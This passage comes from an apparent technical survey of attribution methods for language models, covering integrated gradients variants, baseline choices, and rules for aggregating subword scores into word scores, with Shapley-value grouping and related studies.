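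Sinha Roy and Kundu ran the same method and found much larger errors, with a median of 33% for DistilBERT on SST-2 and 110% for BERT on IMDB. It isn't clear why their DistilBERT result differs so much from the original 5%. With errors this large, a developer can't read a score as a token's share of the output. The ranking of tokens may be less affected, since log-odds hardly changed between 10 and 300 points.

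### Moving one token at a time

Enguehard also points out that the straight path moves every word towards the baseline at once, so the blended text may no longer mean anything like the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients scores each token in turn, moving only that token, normally from the mask token to the actual word, and keeping all the others fixed.

The scores no longer add up to the difference between the text and a fully masked text. Completeness holds for each token separately:

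scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with token i masked)

The right-hand side of this equation is the drop in output when a mask replaces the token, which takes one extra run of the model and no gradients to compute. Enguehard uses 50 points per token to approximate the same number, then divides all the scores in a text by a common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking. The method is therefore a form of occlusion, and its exact scores don't depend on how the model behaves between the mask and the word.

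Scoring each token by how much the output drops when that token alone is masked solves the problem with f = x₁x₂ and h = x₁²x₂. Masking either token lowers the output from 1 to 0 in both models, so every token scores 1. But the scores then add up to 2 for an output of 1. When either of two words is enough for the prediction, as in x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, masking one changes nothing because the other remains. Both words score 0, while ordinary integrated gradients gives each ½. This could happen with a review that calls a film both "terrible" and "awful".

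Enguehard repeated the experiments of Sanyal and Ren with both padding and mask baselines. The table shows comprehensiveness on SST-2, where higher is better.

| Baseline | Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Straight path | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Padding | Discretized | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Padding | Sequential | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Mask | Straight path | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
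| Mask | Discretized | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Mask | Sequential | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

Switching the baseline from padding to the mask token improved the results of the straight path far more than discretizing the path did. With the mask baseline, the straight path beat the discretized one in 26 of 27 comparisons across the three models, three datasets and three measures. Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. The sequential method did best in most settings and was much less sensitive to the choice of baseline.

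Its running time grows with the length of the text. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took about five days on one GPU. Using fewer points reduces the time. On SST-2, ten points per token took about as long as 250 points on the ordinary path and still gave better log-odds (−1.14 against −0.999).

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared the sequential method with ordinary integrated gradients on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed behaviour, and found little benefit. The sequential method improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 seconds for ordinary integrated gradients.

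### Evenly spaced anchors

Sinha Roy and Kundu also use a path that passes close to real words, but try to keep its points from drifting or bunching together. This can happen in the original discretized method because each search starts from the previous anchor. Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients first places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then chooses an anchor among the nearest tokens to each point and applies the same monotonic adjustment. It uses the mask token as the baseline.

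On SST-2 with DistilBERT, log-odds improved to −1.653, from −0.950 for the straight path and −1.229 for the older discretized method. The completeness error was lower than the older method's in every test, but the median error was still between 15% and 31%. The gain was small on questions about Wikipedia passages, where masking the top half of the tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.742 for the start of the answer, compared with 0.732 for the straight path.

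These comparisons probably combine the effects of a new path and a new baseline. The SST-2 results for the straight path match those of Sanyal and Ren, who used padding, to three decimal places on all three measures. With the mask baseline, Enguehard's straight path reached a comprehensiveness of 0.445 on DistilBERT and 0.345 on BERT, compared with 0.389 and 0.293 for the uniform method. The two papers ran separate experiments, but their results for the straight path with padding are almost the same, so the comparison is reasonable. It suggests that the mask token produced most of the gain, rather than the bent path.

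### Whether the tests favour a matching baseline

A mask baseline may do well simply because the test also replaces tokens with masks, and the same could be true of a padding baseline when the test uses padding. The method would then score well for predicting the effect of one artificial edit, even if it didn't reflect how the model uses ordinary text.

Enguehard's results suggest that this is a real problem for log-odds. Gradient × input has no baseline, so its results should be the same in the mask and padding experiments. For BERT on SST-2, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency were almost identical in both, but its log-odds changed from −0.454 with padding to −0.263 with masks, probably because the log-odds test replaced tokens with the baseline token. This makes the log-odds in the two experiments hard to compare. It also favours the sequential method, which ranks tokens by the effect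 of masking them one at a time and is then tested by masking the top 20% together.

The objection doesn't explain the whole benefit of the mask token. Sanyal and Ren define comprehensiveness by deleting tokens. In Enguehard's tests on DistilBERT, changing the baseline from padding to the mask raised the straight path's comprehensiveness from 0.251 to 0.445. The score for gradient × input stayed at 0.112, which suggests that Enguehard also deleted tokens. The planted-token tests of Bastings and colleagues don't remove any tokens, and the mask baseline usually did better than zero vectors on BERT in those tests too.

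Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite in a test that removes words. They compared zero, mask, padding and average baselines on four datasets. The mask token was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three did about equally well. The mask token is therefore not the best choice for every model, even among relatives of BERT. The researchers chose zero vectors, partly because they gave the lowest baseline output for most text lengths. Zero vectors may have worked here because the position vectors stayed in place, in which case the path also changed the direction of the input.

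For decoder models, *Jacobian Scopes* repeats the same test on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. It replaces the highest-scoring tokens with either zero vectors or padding tokens and measures the change in the log probability of the correct word, so more negative results are better. Integrated gradients uses a zero baseline throughout.

| Model and task | Integrated gradients, zero replacement | Gradient × input, zero replacement | Integrated gradients, padding replacement | Gradient × input, padding replacement |
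|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3-1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

On Gemma-3-4B, integrated gradients lost its lead when the replacement no longer matched its baseline, as the objection predicts. On Gemma-3-1B, however, it did much worse than gradient × input when the replacement matched its baseline, and equally well when the replacement was padding. A matching baseline is therefore not always an advantage, but the choice of replacement can change which method looks better.

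*Jacobian Scopes* concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models. Its results apply to one version of the method, with a zero baseline, 20 points and a norm that discards the sign of each component. By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer the outputs of language and vision-language models, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input.

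## Combining the scores of word pieces into a word score

Multilingual BERT splits "desagradable" into three tokens and Spanish BERT keeps it as one, so any gradient method produces three scores for the word in the first model and one in the second. To highlight the whole word, software must identify its tokens and combine their scores with an aggregation rule. The rule can determine whether a split word ranks above or below its neighbours, but few studies have compared rules directly.

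### Matching pieces to words

Software can match tokens to words using:

- Continuation marks: WordPiece's "##", as in "phen", "##omen", "##al".
- Space marks: SentencePiece, a tokenization library, replaces each space with "▁", so "▁phen", "omen" and "al" form one word. GPT-2's tokenizer uses "Ġ" in the same way.
- Character offsets: the tokenizer records which characters of the original text each token covers.

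Offsets still work when a tokenizer alters the text before cutting it, for example by turning "é" into "e". According to the *Tokenizers documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used tokenizers, tracking how the altered text aligns with the original is essential for mapping tokens back to the original. But offsets only locate the tokens, so the developer still needs to know where each word begins and ends.

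Punctuation often ends up in the wrong unit. The tutorial for Inseq, the attribution library of Sarti and colleagues, uses the sentence "Hello world, here's the Inseq library!" The tokenizer puts no space mark on the comma, the apostrophe, the "s" or the exclamation mark, so a program that relies on space marks attaches them to the preceding word. This produces units such as "world,", "here's" and "library!", and the comma's score counts towards "world". BERT's tokenizer has the opposite problem because it splits the text at punctuation first, so "here's" becomes "here", an apostrophe and "s", with no "##" to connect them.

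Wrong settings can also cause errors. Inseq looks for "▁" by default. If the text doesn't contain it, the library issues a warning and merges nothing. If a user supplies "##" but forgets to specify that it marks continuations, the code treats each "##" piece as the start of a word and attaches the following words to it, without a warning. The code also never merges the last token into a word. This is harmless if that token is an end-of-text marker, but if the text ends in a split word, the final piece keeps a separate score.

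A program that treats each "▁" as the start of a word could count runs of spaces, which are common in program code, as words. In the tokenizer that AI21's *Special tokens and whitespaces* describes, runs of two and four spaces have their own tokens, and every line starts with an extra space.

Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that standard byte-pair encoding and Unigram assume spaces between words, while SentencePiece works directly on the raw text. SentencePiece can therefore tokenize a sentence without spaces, but the result has at most one space mark, at the start, so the attribution software would merge the whole sentence into one word. The word boundaries have to come from a separate program or from human annotators.

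Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, combines the tokenizer's marks with alignment to the original text, then corrects the remaining errors in word boundaries and punctuation.

### Seven rules and one example

Suppose a text has two words. The first has three pieces, which score +0.30, −0.20 and +0.10. The second is a single token that scores +0.25, so its word score is 0.25 under every rule below.

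| Rule | Definition | Score of the split word | Total for both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the piece scores | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Mean | Divide the sum by the number of pieces | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Maximum | Keep the highest score | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Largest absolute value | Keep the score furthest from zero, with its sign | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| First piece | Keep the first score | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Last piece | Keep the last score | 0.10 | 0.35 |
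| Sum of absolute values | Drop the signs, then add | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The sum, the mean and the last piece give the split word a lower score than the other word, while the remaining rules give it a higher one. A developer looking for the most important word would therefore get different answers from the same token scores, depending on the rule.

Only the sum preserves completeness. The four token scores add up to 0.45, and adding them within each word only groups the terms differently:

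Σ over words (Σ over the word's pieces scoreᵢ) = Σᵢ scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

The other rules can match this total by coincidence, but nothing guarantees it.

Another drawback of keeping the largest absolute value is that a small change in one piece's score can flip the sign of the word's score. If the second piece scored −0.29, the word's score would still be +0.30. If it scored −0.31, the word's score would become −0.31, and the highlight would change from strong support to strong opposition. The sum would only fall from 0.11 to 0.09.

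### Which words each rule favours

Tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces than common ones, so any rule that depends on the number of pieces also depends on how rare a word is. Suppose every token has a gradient norm of 0.1. Summing the norms gives a word with four pieces a score of 0.4, four times that of an unsplit word. Taking the mean or the maximum gives both words 0.1.

Taking the maximum still tends to give split words higher scores when token scores vary, because each piece is another chance of a high score. If token scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average maximum would be 0.50 for one piece, 0.67 for two and 0.80 for four.

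The mean has the opposite bias. If one of a word's three pieces scores 0.6 and the other two score 0, the mean is 0.2. The word then ranks below an unsplit word with a score of 0.25, although it contributes more than twice as much to the output.

When token scores are signed, summing them makes the scores of split words more variable but doesn't automatically make them higher, because positive and negative scores can cancel. If token scores were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score of a four-piece word would have a standard deviation of 0.2 under the sum and 0.05 under the mean. Split words would therefore appear at both ends of the ranking too often under the sum and too rarely under the mean.

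Keeping only one piece's score avoids direct dependence on the number of pieces but discards the other scores. Researchers who study a model's internal vectors sometimes keep only one piece's vector. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) represents a split word by the vector of its first piece, such as "art" in "art", "##ist". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives a possible reason to prefer the last piece in models that read from left to right. In 85% of the words it evaluates, a feed-forward layer adds information about the whole word's meaning at the last piece's position.

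These choices are harder to justify for attribution scores at the input. Once the model has built a representation of the whole word, the vector at the last piece contains information from the earlier pieces, but the last piece's input embedding does not. Its score therefore doesn't include what the other pieces contributed.

In the job-title experiment of Sarti and colleagues, counting only the first token of the Turkish title "bilim insanı" ("scientist", literally "science person") leaves the word for "person" out of the title's score. The researchers reported correlations between the titles' scores and the gender imbalance in each occupation of 0.25 for the gradient, 0.22 for gradient × input and 0.09 for integrated gradients. Another aggregation rule might have changed these figures.

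### Signed contributions, norms and the order of merging

Signed contributions can be added to give a joint contribution. If one piece raises the output by 0.30 and another lowers it by 0.20, their joint contribution is 0.10. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) use this property to add token scores into sentence scores, both for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. They note that this step also relies on the common assumption that the features are independent. The sum can differ from the score the method would give the larger unit if it treated that unit as one feature.

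The L2 norm of the gradient for one word piece is the largest first-order effect on the output of moving that piece's embedding by a distance of 1. Adding the norms of two pieces gives the largest first-order effect of moving both embeddings by that distance each. This sum isn't the word's contribution to the output, because a gradient norm isn't a share of the output. A word with more pieces gets a higher score partly because more embeddings are moved.

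The order of merging matters too. Suppose a word's two pieces have gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0).

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients, then take the norm | 0 | The largest effect of moving both embeddings by the same vector of length 1 |
| Take the norms, then add | 6 | The largest effect of moving each embedding by a distance of 1 |
| Join the gradients into one vector, then take the norm | 4.24 | The largest effect of a combined movement of length 1 |

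The result of 0 means only that applying the same shift to both embeddings has no first-order effect, because the two pieces' effects cancel. The pieces don't have to move together, so the output can still be highly sensitive to the word, and adding the gradients first can hide this. The joined vector treats the word's embeddings as one long input and limits their total movement, but its norm still tends to grow with the number of pieces. With four gradients of equal norm, the joined vector's norm is twice that of one gradient, whatever their directions.

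For gradient × input and integrated gradients, summing over each token's embedding dimensions and then over the word's pieces gives the same word score as summing in the reverse order. The two orders can give different scores if either step uses a norm, a maximum or an absolute value.

### Attention to and from a word

Attention weights need two aggregation rules because a word can both receive and give attention. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether individual attention heads in BERT follow grammatical relations between words. The tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in their data. They summed the weights over a split word's pieces for attention to the word and averaged them for attention from it.

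Averaging the attention from a word's pieces keeps the total attention from each word at 1. Suppose the first piece of a word gives 0.2 of its attention to the word "film" and 0.8 to its own word, while the second piece gives 0.6 to "film" and 0.4 to its own word. The mean attention from the whole word is 0.4 to "film" and 0.6 to itself, which adds up to 1. Summing the weights from both pieces instead would give a total of 2.

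Adding the attention weights that a word's pieces receive treats attention as a quantity the pieces share, like signed contributions. But it favours split words when attention is diffuse. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens gives a three-piece word three times as much as an unsplit word. Clark and colleagues took the word with the most attention as each head's prediction, so adding the weights could affect those predictions. Only about 8% of the words were split, so the overall effect was probably limited.

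*Logion* (2023), a study of ancient Greek texts, uses the same pair of rules. *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?* (2020) instead averages the attention that a word's characters receive. Averaging removes the advantage of longer words, but the word scores no longer add up to 1.

### Software defaults and published studies

Inseq merges dimensions by default but leaves word pieces separate. For gradient methods, it takes the L2 norm over the dimensions and rescales the scores to add to 1 for each generated token. To get word scores, the user has to add the "subwords" aggregator, which keeps the score with the largest absolute value. In the Inseq documentation's example, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7, whereas their sum would be −0.3. Norms are never negative, so on the default gradient scores this rule returns the maximum.

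Users can replace this rule with others from Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023), including the sum, mean, maximum and vector norm. They can also choose whether to merge the pieces or take the norms first. Suppose two pieces have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4). Merging the pieces first, by applying the default rule to each dimension, gives (3, 4), which has a norm of 5. Taking the norms first gives 3 and 4, and the default rule then keeps 4.

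These defaults don't preserve completeness, even for integrated gradients. To preserve it, a user has to sum the attributions over both embedding dimensions and word pieces, and turn off the rescaling.

Published studies use different rules, partly because they have different aims. Ghosh adds the SHAP values of word pieces to preserve their additive property. In that study of two models that detect biased language in news, the words with the highest average absolute scores include "antisemitic", "flippantly" and "heartlessness". Tokenizers probably split some of these words, so adding the values may have raised their rank. A bias detector might also rely on such words, and the ranking alone can't separate the two explanations.

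*Learning to Explain* (2026) compares the output of attribution methods with words that humans marked, and gives each word the maximum of its piece scores. The stated reason is to make the evaluation independent of how the tokenizer splits words. Taking the maximum gives every method a score per word, which matches the human data, but it doesn't remove the effect of splitting. If a method wrongly selects each piece 10% of the time, independently of the others, it wrongly selects an unsplit word 10% of the time and a three-piece word 27% of the time.

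### Tests that vary the rule

The closest published comparison combines tokens into whole examples rather than word pieces into words. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) studies prompts that contain several worked examples, and scores each example by the sum or the maximum of its token scores. Both rules gave the same overall trend. Averaging the token embeddings and scoring each example as one unit also made little difference, except for gradient × input on one task.

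This is weak evidence about words. Summing scores favours longer units. Examples in a prompt may be similar in length, which would limit this bias, but words in the same sentence often differ in their number of pieces. An overall trend can also stay the same when the rankings within individual texts change.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, varied the rule for merging dimensions and kept the rule for merging words fixed. They gave multilingual models the same sentence in English and in another language, assuming that a faithful method should give matching words similar scores. When several foreign words matched one English word, Zaman and Belinkov added the foreign words' scores, so "20" and "Uhr" together corresponded to "8pm". The table gives the average rank correlation between the two languages' scores.

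| Method | Mean over dimensions | L2 norm over dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Plain gradient | 0.568 | 0.566 |

The plain gradient shows almost no difference because the software had already removed the signs before taking the mean. The choice had a very large effect on the other two methods. The test avoids the unnatural texts that deleting tokens creates, but consistency across languages doesn't prove faithfulness. Norms may also agree because matching words have similar frequencies or because the sum favours words with several counterparts. Zaman and Belinkov didn't test whether a mean or a maximum over the matching words would have changed the results.

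Merging scores afterwards doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that the agreement score for merged word scores across experimental conditions was at or below 0.6 in every comparison. It had predicted that they would agree better than scores for short stretches of sound, because merging should smooth out small variations. Agreement was much higher for methods that altered the sound of a whole word at once.

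Many faithfulness tests remove individual tokens, so they don't need a rule for combining the scores of word pieces. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can score words, but its main test ranks and masks subword tokens to allow a fair comparison with other methods. Such a test can show that the token scores are faithful without showing that the word scores are.

### Comparing word scores with human data

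People mark whole words, so comparisons with their highlights need a rule for combining the scores of word pieces. A common measure of plausibility, rather than faithfulness, comes from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark that includes human highlights. The measure uses precision (the fraction of selected tokens that humans marked) and recall (the fraction of marked tokens that were selected) at each threshold in the token ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve is larger when the marked tokens rank near the top.

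*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) compares a RoBERTa sentiment classifier with human highlights and eye movements during reading. The researchers scored tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation and gave each word the highest score among its pieces. They selected as many top-scoring words as the human annotators had marked. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

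| Comparison on film-review sentences | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Model and human highlights | 0.46 |
| Human highlights and eye movements | 0.31 |
| Model and eye movements | 0.26 |

These figures are for one rule, so they don't show whether the maximum agrees with people better than the sum or the mean does. The comparison is especially difficult with eye movements because readers tend to look longer at long and rare words, which tokenizers also tend to split. A rule that favours split words could therefore agree better with eye movements even if the classifier doesn't rely on those words.

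Word class could have a similar effect. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compares six attribution methods on sentence pairs in which three annotators marked the important words, with each word's human score being the fraction of annotators who marked it. The researchers suspected that attribution methods disagree partly because they favour different classes of words. Tokenizers rarely split common function words such as "the", so summing the norms of a word's pieces would raise the scores of some nouns and verbs relative to function words. A method could then appear to prefer nouns because of the aggregation rule.

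### How readers interpret a highlighted word

The words around a highlighted word affect how readers judge its importance. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed 100 participants 150 Wikipedia sentences with words coloured by importance, and told them that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The importance scores used for colouring were random in the first experiment (64 participants) and SHAP values in the second (36 participants).

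The word's own colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but the neighbouring words also had an influence. With random scores, the effect depended on whether the two words formed a common phrase:

- In a phrase such as "New York", a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, while a weakly coloured "New" made it seem less important.
- Outside a phrase, a strongly coloured neighbour on either side made the word seem less important.
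- The right-hand neighbour within a phrase had no significant effect.

The evidence for some of these effects is fairly weak, with p-values of 0.038 for a left-hand neighbour within a phrase and 0.049 for a right-hand neighbour outside one. The pattern also changed with SHAP values, where right-hand neighbours within a phrase could push the rating in either direction, depending on the word's own score. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related. They present the study as proof that such influence can occur, and limit its conclusions to English text and this type of display.

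The participants saw whole words, so the study doesn't directly show how people read separately coloured pieces. If pieces influence each other as words in a phrase do, a strongly coloured "desa" could make "##grada" seem more important than its score indicates. Merging the scores would prevent this within a word, but the same problem could still arise between "New" and "York".

Larger units can help readers with some tasks. Zafar and colleagues asked people to label texts that had no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights covered about 10% of each text. On texts of several sentences, people labelled more accurately with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words, and took about the same time or less. The experiment didn't include highlighted word pieces.

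Jacovi and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding that a word's length affects how important readers think it is, even after accounting for its colour. In the earlier work, readers could rate longer words as more important. Long words are also more likely to be split into several pieces, so adding the pieces' gradient norms could exaggerate a long word's importance twice, first in the score and then in the reader's judgement.

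## Scoring a whole word as one unit

Software can treat a word as a single feature by removing or replacing all its pieces together and measuring how the output changes. This avoids the need for a rule to combine piece scores. With Shapley values, the word's score can differ from the sum of its pieces' scores.

### What remains after removing one piece

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes new features of Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch. Its example prompt begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer". Replacing only "Palm" leaves an unlikely name for a Florida city, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the city matters.

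The same problem occurs inside words. One tokenizer cuts "spending" into "_sp" and "ending". Deleting "_sp" leaves "ending", which is a different word, and deleting "ending" leaves "sp", which isn't a word. The underscore marks the space before the word, so deleting "_sp" from "They cut spending last year" produces "They cutending last year". The score for "_sp" then also reflects damage to the word "cut".

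Deleting both pieces gives "They cut last year", which is still awkward but consists of real words. Replacing both gives a natural sentence, such as "They cut taxes last year". Unlike in a gradient-based swap estimate, the replacement can have a different number of tokens, because the software runs the model on the new text.

### Why grouping doesn't change gradient scores

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, scoring the word as one unit gives the same result as adding up its pieces. Let W be the set of tokens in the word, and join their embeddings into one long vector x_W with gradient ∇_W f. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so

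∇_W f · x_W = Σ over i in W (∇ᵢf · xᵢ)

The same holds for integrated gradients if all the tokens in the text move together along a straight path:

(x_W − b_W) · ∫₀¹ ∇_W f(b + α(x − b)) dα = Σ over i in W (scoreᵢ)

The path and the gradients are the same whether the software counts the word as one feature or three.

Grouping matters if it changes the path, as it would in Enguehard's sequential method, which moves one token at a time. Suppose that masking any one piece of a three-piece word lowers the output by 0.6, and masking all three also lowers it by 0.6. The piece scores add up to 1.8, but moving the whole word at once gives a score of 0.6.

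### Why grouping changes Shapley values

Let a word have pieces a and b, let c be one other word, and give each the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Consider two models:

- f = abc, which outputs 1 only when a, b and c are all present.
- h = c + ab − abc, which outputs 1 when c is present or both a and b are.

The Shapley value averages over the six orders in which three features can be added. In the first model, the output rises when the last feature is added. Each feature is last in two orders, so each scores 1/3 and the two pieces total 2/3. In the second model, adding c raises the output whenever c comes first or second. This happens in four orders, so c scores 2/3 and the two pieces total 1/3. If the word is one unit, there are only two orders, and adding the word raises the output in one of them, so the word scores 1/2.

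| Output is 1 when | Sum of the piece scores | Word as one unit |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c are all present | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| c is present, or both a and b are | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Adding the pieces' scores overstates the word's score in the first model and understates it in the second, compared with the word's score when the tokenizer keeps it whole.

The size of the difference depends on how Shapley values divide each product's coefficient, which is equally among the features in it. If a product contains k pieces of the word and m other single-token words, adding the piece scores gives the word k/(k + m) of the coefficient, while scoring the word as one unit gives it 1/(1 + m). These fractions differ only if the product contains at least two pieces of the word and at least one other word. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) finds the same pattern for groups of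 features in general, with two-way interactions canceling and only higher-order interactions with features outside the group remaining.

Such interactions are probably common in language. "Desa", "##grada" and "##ble" mean "unpleasant" only together, and a negation elsewhere in the sentence can reverse their effect. For a product of three pieces and one other word, the split word gets 3/4 of the coefficient if its pieces' scores are added and 1/2 if it is scored as one unit.

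Integrated gradients avoids the disagreement, but its score for the word still depends on the split, even if the software groups the word's coordinates into one unit. With a baseline of zero, the word scores 2/3 in the first model and 1/3 in the second. If it were one token, it would score ½ in both. The scores differ because a and b are both ½ halfway along the path, so their product is ¼, whereas a single token's value there would be ½.

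### Grouped players in game theory

Both results have counterparts in cooperative game theory, where Shapley values originated. Aumann–Shapley pricing divides the cost of producing several goods among them. The price per unit of each good is its marginal cost, averaged as all quantities grow in proportion from zero to their final amounts. Integrated gradients applies this formula to embedding coordinates, with the model's output in place of the cost. The charge for a bundle of goods is the sum of the charges for its parts, just as a word's score is the sum of its pieces' scores.

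Guillermo Owen proposed a different solution in 1977 for players who form groups in advance. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. In the example, this rules out the two orders in which c comes between a and b. In both models, a and b then score 1/4 each and c scores 1/2. The scores of a and b add up to 1/2, which is the Shapley value of the word as one unit.

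Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) compare grouping features before computing Shapley values with summing the individual features' values afterwards in *groupShapley*. They prove that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They say both conditions are rarely met in practice. They prefer grouping beforehand because the sums are not, in general, proper Shapley values for the groups.

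Grouping also reduces computation. The exact formula for one Shapley value has 2^(M−1) terms for M features, but only 2^(G−1) for G groups. Putting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. Grouping word pieces into words saves much less, because most words have only a few pieces. For a text of 20 words and 30 tokens, it cuts the number of terms from 2²⁹ to 2¹⁹, a factor of about 1,000.

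Jullum and colleagues also measured the disagreement in simulations with ten features, divided into three or five groups. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model didn't by itself increase the disagreement, but correlation between the features did. The first result is consistent with the cancellation of two-way interactions. In a non-linear model, however, interactions between pairs of features produced a large disagreement even when the features were independent. Algebraically, these interactions should cancel too, whatever their shape. The researchers estimated the expected outputs from 1,000 random samples, but it isn't clear whether sampling error explains the result.

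### Custom features in Captum

In Captum, a developer writes a text template and lists the parts to score. For the prompt about Dave, the features are "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", and the suggested replacements are "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". The developer can also supply a set of possible replacements, such as common first names, for Captum to sample from.

Miglani and colleagues used sampled Shapley values to score these features against three hobbies in the model's continuation. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. "Dave" and "His" scored positive for golfing and negative for cooking, which the researchers call a potentially biased association.

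Treating each whole word as a feature can still produce unnatural text. If a city and its state are separate features, the sampling can create "Seattle, FL" and "Palm Coast, WA", and if a name and its pronoun are separate, it can pair "Dave" with "Her". Captum can use a mask to group each pair into one feature with a single score. Words in a phrase can therefore have the same problem as pieces of a word, and the developer has to decide how much to group.

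The library also offers feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output. This takes one run per feature plus one for the original text. But like Enguehard's method, it gives two features a score of 0 when either one alone is enough for the prediction.

### From sentences to words

Defining features by hand isn't practical for long documents. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) presents MExGen, which uses a language parser to divide the text into sentences, phrases and words. It scores the sentences first, then divides only the highest-scoring ones into smaller units and scores the text again. It scores a unit by deleting it and measuring how much the model's output changes. If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar the new output is to the original.

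The researchers tested three scoring methods:

- Leave-one-out deletes one unit at a time.
- C-LIME fits a linear model, as LIME does, but deletes at most two or three units at once and uses about five to ten runs per unit. LIME normally uses thousands of runs regardless of length.
- L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by deleting only a unit and its near neighbours.

Suppose an article has 20 sentences with five phrases each. Scoring every phrase with C-LIME at ten runs per unit takes 1,000 runs. MExGen scores the sentences first, which takes 200 runs. It then divides the top three sentences into 15 phrases and scores them with the 17 remaining sentences, which takes another 320. The total is 520 runs, but MExGen can miss an important phrase in a sentence with a low overall score.

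The main test ranks units by score per token and deletes them from the highest down until 20% of the tokens are gone. It measures how far the output moves from the original as the area under the resulting curve. The table compares MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which gives every token in a span the same score. PartitionSHAP had at least as many model runs as MExGen.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
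|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM summaries, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD questions, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in every combination tested except Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, one of eight. The scoring algorithms differed as well as the units, so this doesn't show that linguistic units caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, C-LIME did clearly better than Captum's version of LIME with the same units and number of runs, so the algorithm matters even when the units are fixed. Neither comparison varies the units alone.

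In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more chose C-LIME than L-SHAP as the better explanation of the model's summaries (p = 0.011), although the two methods had almost the same deletion-test scores in the table. This is evidence that people find C-LIME's explanations more plausible, but not that the explanations are more faithful to the model.

### Interactions between words

Even whole words can be too small a unit. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a separate score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. Masking only "never" leaves "fails to impress" and turns the model's judgement negative, so the positive meaning depends on both words together.

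SPEX gives scores to combinations of words as well as to single words. It masks many different sets of words, runs the model on each version, and approximates the output as

f(m) ≈ Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

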